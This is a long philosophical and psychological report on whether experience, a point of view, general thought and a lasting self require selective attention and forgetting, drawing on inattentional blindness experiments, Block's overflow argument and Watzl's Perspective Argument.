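# Whether Conscious Experience and Personal Identity Require Selective Attention and Forgetting

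## Four claims about selection, forgetting and the self

Selective attention is giving some of the available information priority over the rest, and forgetting is losing a memory or access to it. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that a creature that never selected and never forgot would lack experience, a point of view, real thoughts, or a lasting self, though most people consider both selection and forgetting to be limitations. The subject belongs to the philosophy of mind and memory, with evidence from experimental psychology and from people with unusual memory or attention.

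Evidence is mixed on whether losing one's memory threatens the self. Intuitively it seems to, and some philosophers going back to John Locke have tied identity to memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) note that in some studies of Alzheimer's disease, losing autobiographical memory affects a patient's sense of self, while in others the sense of self survives amnesia as long as personality traits stay intact. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* summarizes their own results, in which moral traits mattered much more than memory in other people's judgments of who a patient is.

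But another tradition holds that remembering everything would destroy the self. In his 1874 essay *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life*, Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a person who could not forget. Such a person "no longer believes in himself", loses himself in a stream of becoming, and in the end hardly dares to lift a finger. Nietzsche thought a healthy person needs both remembering and forgetting. William James argued similarly in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that if we remembered everything, we would usually be as badly off as if we remembered nothing, because recalling a stretch of time would take as long as the stretch itself had taken. Jorge Luis Borges later created the best-known character to illustrate the idea, Funes, a man who cannot forget.

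These writers' concerns differ. Nietzsche's man loses his belief in himself and his power to act, whereas a person with the memory James describes would mostly lose time.

### The claims and their independence

At least four claims run together in this tradition:

- The experience claim: without selective attention there is no experience.
- The perspective claim: without differences of salience, that is, differences in how much things stand out for a subject, there is no subjective perspective, no point of view that belongs to one subject and not to another.
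- The thought claim: without forgetting there is no general thought and nothing has meaning.
- The identity claim: without selection and forgetting there is no lasting self.

Any one of the four claims could be true and the other three false. Suppose Nora is talking with a friend at a crowded party. The friend is describing a new job, while a stranger behind Nora tells a story about a missed train, music plays and a fridge hums.

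Suppose that only the experience claim is true. Then Nora hears only what she attends to, but attention is all or nothing, so no part of what she hears stands out from the rest. She still has a perspective, because she hears the sounds from her own spot in the room. She can think in general terms while keeping every memory, and she can remain the same person through a dreamless night in which she attends to nothing. Now suppose that only the perspective claim is true. If nothing stood out for Nora, the sounds of the party would still make up an experience, but from nobody's point of view in particular. The human being at the party would still persist, and could keep every memory and think in general terms.

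The thought claim could be the only true one. In that case, a Nora who neither selects nor forgets has vivid experience from her own point of view, even when nothing in the room stands out, and she remains the same person for decades. But because she never loses a detail, she can't see that tonight's conversation and last week's have anything in common. If only the identity claim is true, she hears, thinks and has a point of view at every moment, but nothing joins the moments into one lasting self.

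The claims are separate unless a further premise connects them, and the philosopher Sebastian Watzl adds one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, he holds that attention is the process by which a mind comes to rank the items in it by priority, and that a mind with no such ranking would have no particular perspective on the world. He adds that conscious experience always comes with a subjective point of view, and concludes that every conscious creature must be attentive. This added premise connects something close to the perspective claim with the experience claim. Anyone who thinks there could be experience from no point of view can accept the rest of the argument and reject its conclusion.

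### Attention, salience and filtering

Kaldas contrasts James's remark that everyone knows what attention is with the claim by Hommel and colleagues, in a 2019 paper, that no one does. The definition used here is deliberately minimal. Nora attends selectively when her mind gives her friend's voice priority over the stranger's, whatever the mechanism and whether or not she chose to.

Salience is the degree to which something stands out for a subject. It depends on the listener as well as the sound. If a stranger says "Nora", the word will stand out to Nora but not to her friend. Filtering something means keeping it out of later processing altogether, rather than giving it less weight.

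Psychologists first drew these distinctions using a laboratory version of the party, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Attention* describes. Listeners heard two streams of speech and repeated one aloud as they heard it. They could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as pitch and loudness. In 1958 Donald Broadbent explained this by proposing that the auditory system has a bottleneck and that a filter selects what passes through it. But Neville Moray found that a listener's own name in the ignored stream could capture attention. A filter that passes only pitch and loudness can't easily explain this, because a name doesn't differ from other words in either. Listeners must have analyzed some of the ignored speech beyond those features, which fits better with a difference in weight between the streams.

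### What counts as forgetting

If Nora can't say a month later what the stranger's story was about, she may not have forgotten it. She may never have taken it in, and Frise (2018) argues in *Forgetting* that forgetting requires earlier learning. She also hasn't forgotten everything she isn't thinking about, since at any given time people aren't recalling most of what they remember.

Now suppose Nora did learn the name of her friend's new employer but can't recall it. Rima Basu's *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022) names three kinds of forgetting. In no-trace forgetting, the memory trace is gone. In archival forgetting, it survives but is hard to reach, like an email on the 137th page of an inbox. In siloing, a person keeps a memory out of certain contexts. If Nora's friend let slip that she hates her present boss and then asked Nora to forget it, Nora might wall the remark off so that it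 plays no part in what she infers or says when she meets the boss. Basu's interest is moral, since she thinks we sometimes owe it to others to forget things about them. Siloing is the least obvious case of forgetting because Nora could still recall the remark at home. This report counts it as forgetting only to the extent that she loses access to the memory in the walled-off contexts, and not if she merely chooses to keep quiet about it.

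It is hard to prove that a forgotten memory has decayed and has not just become inaccessible, as Noba's textbook chapter *Forgetting and Amnesia* notes. James retells a story from Coleridge about an illiterate young woman who, in a fever, spoke whole sentences of Latin, Greek and Hebrew. A physician traced them to an old pastor who had taken her in as a child and used to read aloud near the kitchen. The anecdote is secondhand, and James concludes only that a memory that seems lost may still be revivable. He dismisses the stronger claim that nobody ever forgets anything completely.

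The difference between kinds of forgetting matters because it determines how demanding the thought and identity claims are. If they require only archival forgetting, a mind could store every moment of its life and still satisfy them, provided most of the store was usually inaccessible, but it could not if they require erasure. Writers in the tradition seldom specify which they mean. Klein, in *An Essay on the Ontological Foundations and Psychological Realization of Forgetting*, goes further than most and treats forgetting as the driving force behind the evolution of memory instead of a breakdown in it. Even if Klein is right about how memory evolved, it doesn't follow that a creature that already has memory must keep forgetting.

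### Experience and access, and two senses of identity

"Experience" in the experience claim means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as hearing music or having a toothache. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) admits that he can't define this without circularity and can only point to examples. He distinguishes it from access, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the rational control of action.

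Block gives an example similar to Nora's party. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realize that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. According to Block, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Nora could notice the fridge's hum in the same way. Block acknowledges that he relies on introspection here, and a critic can reply that Nora had no experience of the hum until she noticed it.

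The example also shows that the experience claim is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody experiences a thing without attending to it, in which case an experienced but unattended hum would refute the claim. Or it may mean only that a creature with no selective attention would have no experience. The hum doesn't refute that version, because Nora is attending to her friend the whole time.

"Identity" also has two senses here. Numerical identity is being the same person at two times. Narrative identity is a person's sense of who they are, formed by a selective story of their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns that questions of this sort are often confused. If someone loses much of her memory, her family may ask whether she is still the same person. They assume she existed before the loss and still exists, and are asking what sort of person she has become.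 Whether she still exists is a separate question, which some philosophers do answer by appeal to memory. On the simplest version of this view, a past or future person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had, or she will then be able to remember one you are having now.

On narrative identity, Basu follows the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, who holds that the answer to "Who am I?" consists of stories that we and others tell about us, and that we drop stories that no longer fit. Ten years on, Nora may describe the party as the evening she decided to change careers, without mentioning the fridge. If a narrative identity is by definition a *selective* story, it trivially requires selection, and the identity claim is true but uninteresting. To have any content, the claim must mean that a complete record of Nora's life could not do for her what the story does.

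The puzzle about memory looks less like a contradiction once we separate the two senses of identity. On some theories, losing every memory might end a person's numerical identity, while keeping every memory might damage only the person's story about themselves. Nietzsche's man who no longer believes in himself must still exist to lack that belief.

### Three strengths of "necessary"

All four claims have the form "without X, there is no Y", and this requirement can be stronger or weaker. Here is what would refute the experience claim at each strength, in the version about whole creatures.

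| The claim is meant to be true of | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Human brains | One real person who has experience while giving nothing priority |
| Any physical mind | An animal, an alien or a machine that has experience without selecting. It need not exist, but the laws of nature must allow it |
| Any possible mind | A mind of any sort, even an immaterial one, that has experience without selecting, in a description that hides no contradiction |

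The other claims work the same way. For example, one real person with a perfect memory and a sound grasp of general ideas would refute the thought claim at every strength, because a real person is also a physical mind and a possible mind.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, no single experiment can establish that attention is always necessary for consciousness, because the claim covers every case and an experiment covers only a few. This is true even if the claim is limited to human brains. Experiments on people provide even less evidence about aliens or angels, so extending the claim to them requires an argument from what experience or a perspective is. A thought experiment, in turn, can refute only the strongest version of the claim. Block imagines a patient who has no visual experience of one part of the visual field but simply finds himself knowing what is there. He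 offers the case to show that access without experience is conceptually possible, and says that he doesn't know whether any actual case exists. Even conceptual possibility has to be shown, because a phrase can be easy to write and still describe something impossible. "The largest whole number" is one such phrase, and "a mind that hears every sound in the room with equal force" may be another.

How widely a claim applies depends on why selection is thought to be necessary. Many psychologists hold that the brain must prioritize because its capacity is limited, in which case a brain with more capacity might not have to. Other theorists, among them Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport, argue that selection is needed to maintain one coherent course of action, so Nora would have to pick a voice to answer even if she could process them all. Their argument applies to anything that acts, while Watzl's,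 if it works, applies to anything with a point of view.

### What "unlimited awareness" runs together

These claims rule out a mind that is often described as having unlimited awareness, or as taking in and keeping everything. That description can mean any of four things.

Nora might store everything, so that her brain permanently keeps a trace of every sound at the party, whether or not she can ever recall it. She might be able to retrieve everything, so that she could recall any moment of the evening if asked, though at any given time she is recalling almost none of it. She might be aware of everything at once, hearing the friend, the stranger, the music and the fridge, each in full, at the same instant. This requires almost no memory, since she could forget it all a second later. Or she might give everything equal weight, so that her friend's news matters no more to her than the hum of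 the fridge. Even a mind aware of only two sounds could do that.

Arguments against one of these claims often don't apply to the others. James's point about remembering everything applies to recall that has to replay the whole of a past period at its original pace. It doesn't apply to storage, or to a memory that could go straight to the relevant moment. The thought claim is about storage or retrieval, depending on which kind of forgetting its defender has in mind, while the perspective claim is only about weight. If Nora stored every sound, could recall any of them and heard them all at once, she might still care more about her friend's voice than about the fridge. In that case the perspective claim would give no reason to deny her a point of view, even though she filtered nothing and forgot nothing.

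## Whether anything is experienced without attention

Psychologists have mostly tested the thing-by-thing version of the experience claim, namely that nobody experiences a thing without attending to it. They test it by showing unexpected objects to people who are busy with something else.

### Inattentional blindness and change blindness

In an early experiment of this kind, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen overlaid transparent videos of people passing basketballs and of a woman walking by with an umbrella. Viewers counted one team's passes, and 79% missed the woman, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. In a later version by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, which sometimes replaced the woman with a person in a gorilla costume, 46% missed the unexpected figure. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who named this effect inattentional blindness, used a simpler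 display. People judged which arm of a small cross was longer, and on one trial a black square appeared next to it. On average, 25% did not notice the square.

In change blindness, people fail to notice that a picture has changed. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark alternated two versions of a picture with a flicker in between, and viewers missed the difference even when each version stayed in view for a relatively long time. A verbal hint beforehand greatly reduced the effect.

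Change blindness is the weaker evidence of the two, because people see the picture before and after the change, perhaps including the part that changes, and may only be failing to compare the two versions. De Brigard and Prinz (2010) reply in *Attention and consciousness* that we experience changes as well as still scenes, and that people who aren't attending to the right spot don't experience the change.

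Both effects support the experience claim only if people don't experience what they don't report. But someone who answers "no" when asked about anything unusual may have seen the object and immediately forgotten it, which psychologists call inattentional amnesia. They may have seen it without registering that it was new. Or they may have had a faint impression and answered "no" because they were unsure.

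Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, also asks whether people miss the object because they aren't attending to it or because they aren't expecting it. The attentional blink gives some reason to think the cause is inattention. People watching a rapid series of items for two targets often miss the second if it follows soon after the first, even though they know to look for it.

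### How attention might make perception conscious

De Brigard and Prinz think attention is both necessary and sufficient for a perception to become conscious. When people search a crowd, track a ball or turn toward a loud bang, information from the senses becomes available to working memory, the small short-term store people use for reasoning and report. They identify attention with whatever process makes the information available in these seemingly very different activities. Their best guess is that attention makes groups of sensory neurons fire in synchrony, which lets their signals reach frontal areas involved in short-term storage.

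A signal can be available to working memory without entering it. On this view, such a signal is already conscious, so people can experience things they never store and can't describe a moment later.

Global neuronal workspace theory gives attention a similar role. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this theory, information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections share it across many brain areas in an abrupt burst of activity called ignition. Before that, specialized processes handle it unconsciously. Attention amplifies signals, and without this amplification they usually don't ignite. In 2006, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues introduced the term "preconscious" for stimuli that are strong enough to become conscious but lack this amplification. The unnoticed gorilla would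 be an example.

On the workspace theory, attention isn't enough for consciousness, because it can also act on signals that never ignite. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues* (2026) describes a possible case. Cues shown to one eye drew people's attention within a tenth of a second, although people couldn't tell which eye had received them. The researchers think attention shifts before the amplification that awareness requires.

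### Sperling's letters and the overflow argument

The best-known argument against tying experience to access begins with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. Sperling suspected that they forgot the rest while reporting, so he asked them to report only one row, which a high, middle or low tone indicated just after the letters vanished. They could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know beforehand which row it would be, about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. The advantage over reporting the whole grid shrank as Sperling delayed the tone, and it was gone by about half a second, according to a teaching page from Hanover College.

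Block (2011) argues in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* that people experience the grid of letters in detail but can report or think about only the few letters that fit in working memory.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme got a similar result with change blindness. People saw a ring of items for half a second, then a gray screen, then the ring again, and had to say whether one marked item had changed. They were right 60% of the time if the marker appeared only with the second ring and 100% if it appeared with the first. If it appeared during the gray screen, after the items had disappeared, they were still right 88% of the time. Lamme concludes that people were conscious of every item from the start, and that attention only determined which ones they could report.

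Ian Phillips points out in *Perception and iconic memory* that arguments from Sperling's data rest on an unquestioned assumption that what people experience doesn't depend on which row the tone picks out. The experience of a brief flash may take a while to form, so the tone could arrive early enough to influence it. People might then experience only the cued row in detail, whichever row that is. Another 2026 paper, *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, gives the idea some support. A matching cue presented after a masked word had disappeared made people better at identifying the word and at detecting that there had been one, but no better at reporting whether it was in capitals.

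Anyone who thinks people experience only a few letters in detail must explain why those people say they saw all the letters. One answer is that they experience the presence of letters without experiencing their particular shapes. Block considers this generic experience peculiar.

Block could be right about overflow even if all experience requires attention. Josh Myers notes that Block's arguments for overflow all rely on some form of visual attention. Sperling's participants were watching the whole grid as closely as they could. De Brigard and Prinz say that attention also spreads across all the items in Lamme's ring, making each available to working memory, but that the second ring overwrites most of them before they are stored there.

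This reply protects Prinz's theory, but it weakens the case for *selective* attention. Attention spread evenly over twelve letters gives no letter priority, though it is still selective in that the grid gets priority over the laboratory walls. But if evenly spread attention is enough for experience, a mind that could attend evenly to everything would meet Prinz's condition without selecting anything.

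Mudrik and colleagues want to end the dispute about access by redefining consciousness so that every conscious state must have both phenomenal quality and access. Information that the rest of the system can't access then counts as unconscious, however rich it is. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), objects that building access into the definition of consciousness can't refute the claim that experience can occur without access. That seems right. Mudrik and colleagues do usefully point out that access can be richer than report, because reporting also takes memory and often language. They leave open whether attention is needed for access, for phenomenal quality or for both.

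### Gist and the double dissociation

Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that attention and consciousness are separate processes and that each can occur without the other, which is known as a double dissociation. Their evidence for consciousness without attention included people's ability to get the gist of a scene, a general sense of what kind of scene it is, after seeing an image for only 30 milliseconds. That leaves little time to focus on anything. People can also recognize faces while doing a second, demanding task.

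Koch and Tsuchiya describe these as cases of consciousness in the "near absence" of attention, and De Brigard and Prinz reply that this still leaves some attention. A small amount might be enough for people to perceive a scene's gist but not its details, which would fit their reports. Michael Cohen and two colleagues strengthened this reply in 2011, when they found that people missed whole natural scenes if the competing task was demanding enough.

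Some evidence for attention without consciousness comes from G.Y., a patient with damage to his primary visual cortex who denied seeing anything in part of his visual field. When a cue in that blind area correctly indicated where a target would appear, he responded faster and made fewer errors. De Brigard and Prinz reply that G.Y. attended to a place, not to the object in it, and that their theory is about attention to objects. They give the same explanation for a harder case, an experiment in which pictures of nudes drew attention to their location even though a stronger image shown to the other eye kept people from consciously seeing them. The distinction between attending to places and attending to objects is reasonable, but it makes Prinz's claim that attention is sufficient for consciousness harder to refute.

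In *Consciousness Without Attention* (2015), Carolyn Dicey Jennings also considers the evidence from gist inconclusive. Her preferred example of consciousness without attention is what she calls conscious entrainment, as when a skilled performer becomes so absorbed that the activity seems to continue on its own. She holds that attention is directed by the subject, and that the absorbed performer has stopped directing it. The broader definition used here doesn't require the subject to set the priorities. A pianist absorbed in a sonata still gives the music priority over the coughing in the hall, so she is attending selectively even if Jennings is right that she isn't in control.

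### What people can report about things they deny noticing

De Brigard and Prinz answer the face experiments with evidence from inattentional blindness. They say that if the faces had received no attention, people would probably have failed to recognize them, as people do in inattentional blindness experiments. In those experiments, they add, people are often at chance when guessing whether an object was there at all.

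Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this assumption on more than 25,000 people in five preregistered online experiments. Three used a task like Mack and Rock's, in which a cross appeared for 200 milliseconds with an unexpected line near the edge of the screen. In the other two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Everyone then answered a standard question about whether they had noticed anything new. They also answered forced-choice questions, such as whether the line had been on the left or the right, and people who said they had noticed nothing had to guess. In three of the experiments, some people were shown no extra object, to measure how often people say "yes" when there is nothing to notice.

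An object is only unexpected once, so each person contributed a single critical trial. Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and analyzed them as if they came from one "super subject". Their measure was *d*′, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a certain answer. It is calculated as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the proportion who say "yes" when there was an object, *F* is the proportion who say "yes" when there wasn't, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Zero means chance. For forced choices one option simply plays the part of "yes", and for left/right questions the researchers divide the result by √2 because such questions are easier. A second measure, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is positive when people are reluctant to say "yes". In the largest experiment *H* was 71% and *F*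 about 7%, which gives a *d*′ of 2.01 and a *c* of 0.45.

The table shows the results for people who had seen an extra object and denied noticing anything.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Denied noticing, of those shown an object | Sensitivity (*d*′) of those who denied noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red line, brief | 374 | 28.6% | Side 0.51 |
| 2. Red or blue line, brief | 1,261 | 27.7% | Color 0.38 |
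| 3. Like 1, with confidence ratings | 5,296 | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (the 204 most confident) |
| 4. Black or white shape, moving | 1,278 | 57.3% | Color 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 |
| 5. Orange or green shape, moving | 10,830 | 29.0% | Color 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 |

All of these values were significantly above chance, except the two for side in experiments 4 and 5. In the first experiment, 63.6% of those who denied noticing anything picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were also reluctant to say "yes" in all three experiments that measured this, with *c* between 0.31 and 0.85.

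The effects are small, especially for moving objects. The *d*′ of 0.82 for color in experiment 4 is probably too high, because people tended to guess that a shape they had missed was the opposite color to the squares they were counting. When Nartker and colleagues switched to orange and green shapes, it fell to 0.12. Someone with no preference between the answers would be right about 52% of the time at a *d*′ of 0.12, and about 55% at 0.23. A study with thousands of participants can detect a real difference even when it is this slight.

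The journal eLife published two critical reviews with the paper, one of which estimated how many people the standard question misclassifies. In experiment 1, 107 people denied noticing anything, and 39 of them chose the wrong side. Presumably about 39 others guessed correctly, so the remaining 29 must have seen something. Moving those 29 to the other group lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. In experiment 5, the same correction lowers the rate by less than three percentage points. On this view, most people who say they saw nothing are correct.

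Nartker and colleagues reply that the calculation wrongly sorts people into those who saw the object and those who didn't. In their model, everyone receives some noisy evidence, and a person can have a trace of the object and still choose the wrong side. The group results alone can't show whether a few people saw something or many people each saw a little.

Experiment 3 might have helped, because it singled out the 204 people who were highly confident that they hadn't noticed anything. They too were above chance. But the 601 people with the next highest level of confidence were not, which is odd if confidence tracks how much people saw. The same reviewer suspects that some participants misread the scale, because 18 of the 204 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those were right. Nartker and colleagues consider the combination coherent, since a radiologist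 can be confident that there is no tumor and also confident that any tumor would be benign. The reviewer suggests excluding the 14 who were right, but excluding only them would bias the result downward. By a rough calculation, excluding all 18 leaves the group right about 57% of the time, which is on the edge of statistical significance, so this result alone is weak evidence.

### Weak experience or unconscious processing

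The other reviewer asks whether above-chance guessing could be a form of subliminal priming. In masked priming experiments, people insist they saw nothing, yet they guess better than chance, and many psychologists conclude that they processed the stimulus unconsciously. Nartker and colleagues accept that their data might also reflect unconscious processing. They favor the view that people weakly experienced the object, because they think a deliberate judgment about its color or shape is evidence of conscious perception unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But they call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main finding.

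Other recent work gives their interpretation some support. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a 2026 review, blindsight like G.Y.'s seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a four-point scale instead of answering "seen" or "not seen". *New methods, old questions* (2025) describes a study in which people made two judgments and picked the one they trusted more. Whenever they discriminated the stimuli above chance, they were also aware of them. Critics of this method reply that people can be aware of something about a stimulus without being aware of the feature in question.

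If, as the weak-experience reading holds, people who guess a shape correctly probably saw it faintly, then by the same reasoning G.Y. probably saw his cues faintly too, and he is no longer a clear case of attention without consciousness. The reading would therefore support Koch and Tsuchiya's claim that consciousness can occur without attention, but weaken the other half of their double dissociation, that attention can occur without consciousness.

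It also wouldn't show that anyone experienced an object without attending to it. Nartker and colleagues didn't measure how much attention the unexpected objects received, and a bright orange shape on the screen for five seconds may well have drawn a little. Their results weaken the main argument that experience needs attention, but they don't provide a clear case of experience without it.

Brain recordings might seem to show what people experience without relying on their reports. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) had people play a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused and people said whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a program to tell "seen" from "unseen" trials by their brain activity, then applied it to the trials without a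 question. On the trials the program labeled "seen", a signal appeared at about 220 to 270 milliseconds, followed by a second stage at about 320 to 550. A later signal that some theorists link to consciousness appeared only when people had to report.

Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo had earlier found that the early signal begins before the brain's response to selecting a target, and they inferred that awareness doesn't depend on attention. De Brigard and Prinz answered that the early signal might only mean that a stimulus is detectable. Their answer is more plausible if awareness also requires a second stage, as Pitts and colleagues suggest.

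Still, the program learned to identify "seen" from people's own reports. If people have faint experiences that they would deny, it will have learned to label them "unseen". In 2007 Block described this circular problem, in which researchers must decide whether consciousness includes whatever makes states reportable before they can find out whether an unreportable state is conscious. In 2012 he bet that the dispute over access would be settled within a decade. Phillips later argued in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that the puzzle remained unsolved, and his disagreement with Mudrik's group in 2026 suggests that it still is.

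### "Some form of attention"

In *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, Lopez and Montemayor (2025) defend a partial dissociation between consciousness and attention. They think that attention can occur without consciousness, but that every kind of consciousness requires some form of attention. They mainly criticize integrated information theory, which doesn't mention attention in its account of what makes a system conscious.

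Integrated information theory explains consciousness by how the parts of a system affect one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its parts taken separately. When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and its internal structure of causes and effects determines what its experience is like. The theory includes no official position on attention, but Koch, who supports it, has continued to hold that selective attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience.

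Lopez and Montemayor argue that the theory needs attention. A tiger in front of you appears in more detail than a tiger in a dream, and they think the best explanation is that attention brings in details from the environment. They also argue that something must determine which information enters the conscious system. In the brain, they say, attention handles the early processing and works like a valve, so consciousness depends on it.

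This argument shows at most that attention helps determine *what* people experience, not that they need attention to experience anything. In an example Lopez and Montemayor themselves use, Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi, who work on the theory, modeled attention in a row of eight simple units by making the middle four easier to activate. Without this change, the row has the same connections and a qualitatively similar causal structure. If the row with "attention" had any experience, the theory would give no obvious reason to deny experience to the row without it. Lopez and Montemayor's argument from the theory also doesn't rule out an earlier suggestion they quote from Pitts and colleagues, that attention may shape the contents of experience without determining whether there is any experience at all.

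Another problem with their broader claim is that "some form of attention" may be too vague to test. They grant that "attention" may name a family of related processes. Dreams look like a counterexample, and they respond that attention in a dream might be diffuse and directed inward. This reply has some support, since they cite models on which brain waves during REM sleep reflect heightened activity in attention mechanisms. But if any apparent counterexample can be explained by a fainter or more diffuse kind of attention, no observation could count against the claim.

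De Brigard and Prinz criticize Mack and Rock for defining attention as the process that brings a stimulus to consciousness, which makes it true by definition that consciousness needs attention. Yet they come close to the same mistake when they answer Koivisto and Revonsuo by saying that if the neglected stimulus had really been unattended, nobody would have experienced it. They infer attention from experience, when the question is whether experience can occur without attention.

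The claim can be tested once someone specifies the form of attention and finds a way to detect it without relying on people's reports of their experience. Prinz's theory could meet these conditions. If researchers found that people experience an object while the neurons representing it show no sign of the synchrony he proposes, that would count against his account of the mechanism. Under the definition of attention used here, the test case is still a person who has experience while giving nothing priority.

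### What the experiments leave open

Everyone in these experiments was comparing lines, counting bounces, playing a game or searching a display, and so was attending to something. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a person with no selective attention at all would have experience. Meditators' reports of awareness without any content are a more promising source.

There is good evidence that people are much less likely to notice and report things they don't attend to. It is unresolved whether they don't experience those things at all or experience them faintly. The evidence better supports the claim that attention affects how much people experience, and how clearly, than the thing-by-thing claim that people experience only what they attend to.

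Even if every human experience requires attention, this wouldn't settle whether experience in other minds does. De Brigard and Prinz don't decide whether attention causes consciousness or is the same process. If attention is a cause, something else might cause consciousness in a differently built mind. If the two are one process in the human brain, it is harder to see how humans could have one without the other, but other creatures might still have experience through a different process. If a mind without neurons is possible, synchronized neurons can't be necessary for its experience. For such minds, the claim that experience requires attention has to rest on an argument like Watzl's.

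## Whether a point of view, and a self that has it, require attention

Watzl's argument doesn't depend on experiments like those on inattentional blindness. He starts from what a point of view is, so if he is right, his conclusion holds for every possible mind. Watzl (2014), in *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*, calls it the Perspective Argument and gives it four premises, which in plain words are:

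1. To be conscious is to have a point of view.
2. To have a point of view is to have experiences that relate to one another as foreground and background.
3. For experiences to relate in this way is for attention to organize them.
4. For attention to organize experiences is for them to form an "attention system".

Watzl concludes that to be conscious is to have experiences that form an attention system. He means each premise to state what something is, not just what accompanies it. He claims to have found only part of the nature of consciousness, so it may have other requirements.

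### Attention systems

Watzl's main example is an itch he has while jazz is playing. While he attends to the itch, it is at the center of his experience and the music is in the background. When he turns to the saxophone, the itch moves to the margin, further out than the piano. Watzl calls the less central experience *peripheral* to the more central one. He treats this relation as basic and doubts anyone can define it in simpler terms, but compares it to a stack of books you want to read, with the most important on top.

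Suppose for Nora at the party, the fridge's hum is peripheral to the stranger's story, and the story is peripheral to her friend's voice. The voice is at the center because it isn't peripheral to anything, and the hum is at the fringe because nothing is peripheral to it. Two experiences are "attentionally connected" if you can get from one to the other in steps, each between two experiences where one is peripheral to the other. The direction of the steps doesn't matter, and each experience is also connected to itself. Formally, if *xPy* means *x* is peripheral to *y*, connectedness is the equivalence closure of *P*, the smallest reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation that includes *P*. An attention system is a set of experiences that are all connected in this way.

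According to Watzl, attention holds an experience together as chemical bonds hold a molecule together. A hydrogen ion and a chlorine ion at opposite ends of the universe don't make a molecule of hydrochloric acid, because nothing bonds them. Similarly, the sound of a saxophone and the feel of an itch make up one experience because attention relates them. But ions exist before they bond, so the analogy leaves open whether the sound could exist without attention relating it to anything. If someone would hear that sound, there is experience without attention, and if nobody would, it is hard to see in what sense it is a sound.

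A bond also has to be more than a comparison. Nora's headache may be more intense than her friend's, but this doesn't join the two headaches into one experience, because it follows from how intense each headache is by itself. If every experience had its own fixed level of attentiveness, being peripheral would be the same sort of comparison, so it couldn't bond experiences either.

Watzl gives two reasons to think there are no such levels. You can put books in order without first giving each one a score, so a mind that only needs to set priorities would waste effort by keeping scores. And on the most popular account of how the brain implements attention, groups of neurons compete by inhibiting one another, and their relative activity decides the outcome. Both reasons are plausible for humans. But a mind that kept scores still seems possible, and Watzl presents his argument as one we can accept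 before doing any empirical research.

Watzl finds the idea behind the second premise in William James, who wrote, "Without selective interest, experience is utter chaos." James added that interest alone gives experience its light and shade, its background and foreground, and so an "intelligible perspective". Taken literally, this allows for experience without selection, as long as the experience is chaotic. Watzl thinks James meant that experience *would be* chaos, and that he was reducing a rival view to absurdity. The Brains Blog's *How attention shapes consciousness*, a post by Watzl about his 2017 book *Structuring Mind*, quotes more of the passage. There James argues against the idea that experience is just an order in the outside world being present to the senses. This fits Watzl's reading, but it also fits the literal one, on which someone could still feel the chaos.

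### Whether being conscious is having a point of view

Watzl considers the first premise intuitive. He quotes Thomas Nagel, who doubted that anything would remain of a bat's experience without the bat's point of view, and Tim Crane, who says that a creature with a mind has a perspective and a daffodil doesn't.

Most people would accept the first premise, that experience requires a point of view, in some sense of "point of view". In the weakest sense, a bat has a point of view if there is something it is like for the bat to be in some state. The premise is then close to a definition of phenomenal consciousness, but it implies nothing about foreground and background. In a stronger sense, a point of view already includes a foreground and a background. The second premise, that a point of view requires both, is then trivial, but anyone who believes in experience from no point of view can reject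 the first. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense.

Watzl acknowledges that everyone uses "point of view" metaphorically here, and he asks what makes the metaphor apt. Arguing from how natural a metaphor seems is somewhat risky. Burnett (2025), in *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem*, argues that historical accidents, which philosophers generally overlook, influence and may distort the analytic debate about attention.

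### Whether a point of view needs a foreground

The second premise is the most controversial, as Watzl himself says. He defends it by comparing experience to perspective drawings, which arrange a scene into what is nearer to the viewer and what is further away. He thinks that experience can't always be spatial in this way, but that attention gives it a non-spatial foreground and background.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive. A street map shows every house in the same way and from no particular place, while a drawing made at a street corner shows some houses large and others half hidden. But the drawing also differs from the map because the artist drew it from a certain spot and because it leaves out the backs of the houses. Either difference might be why we say it has a point of view.

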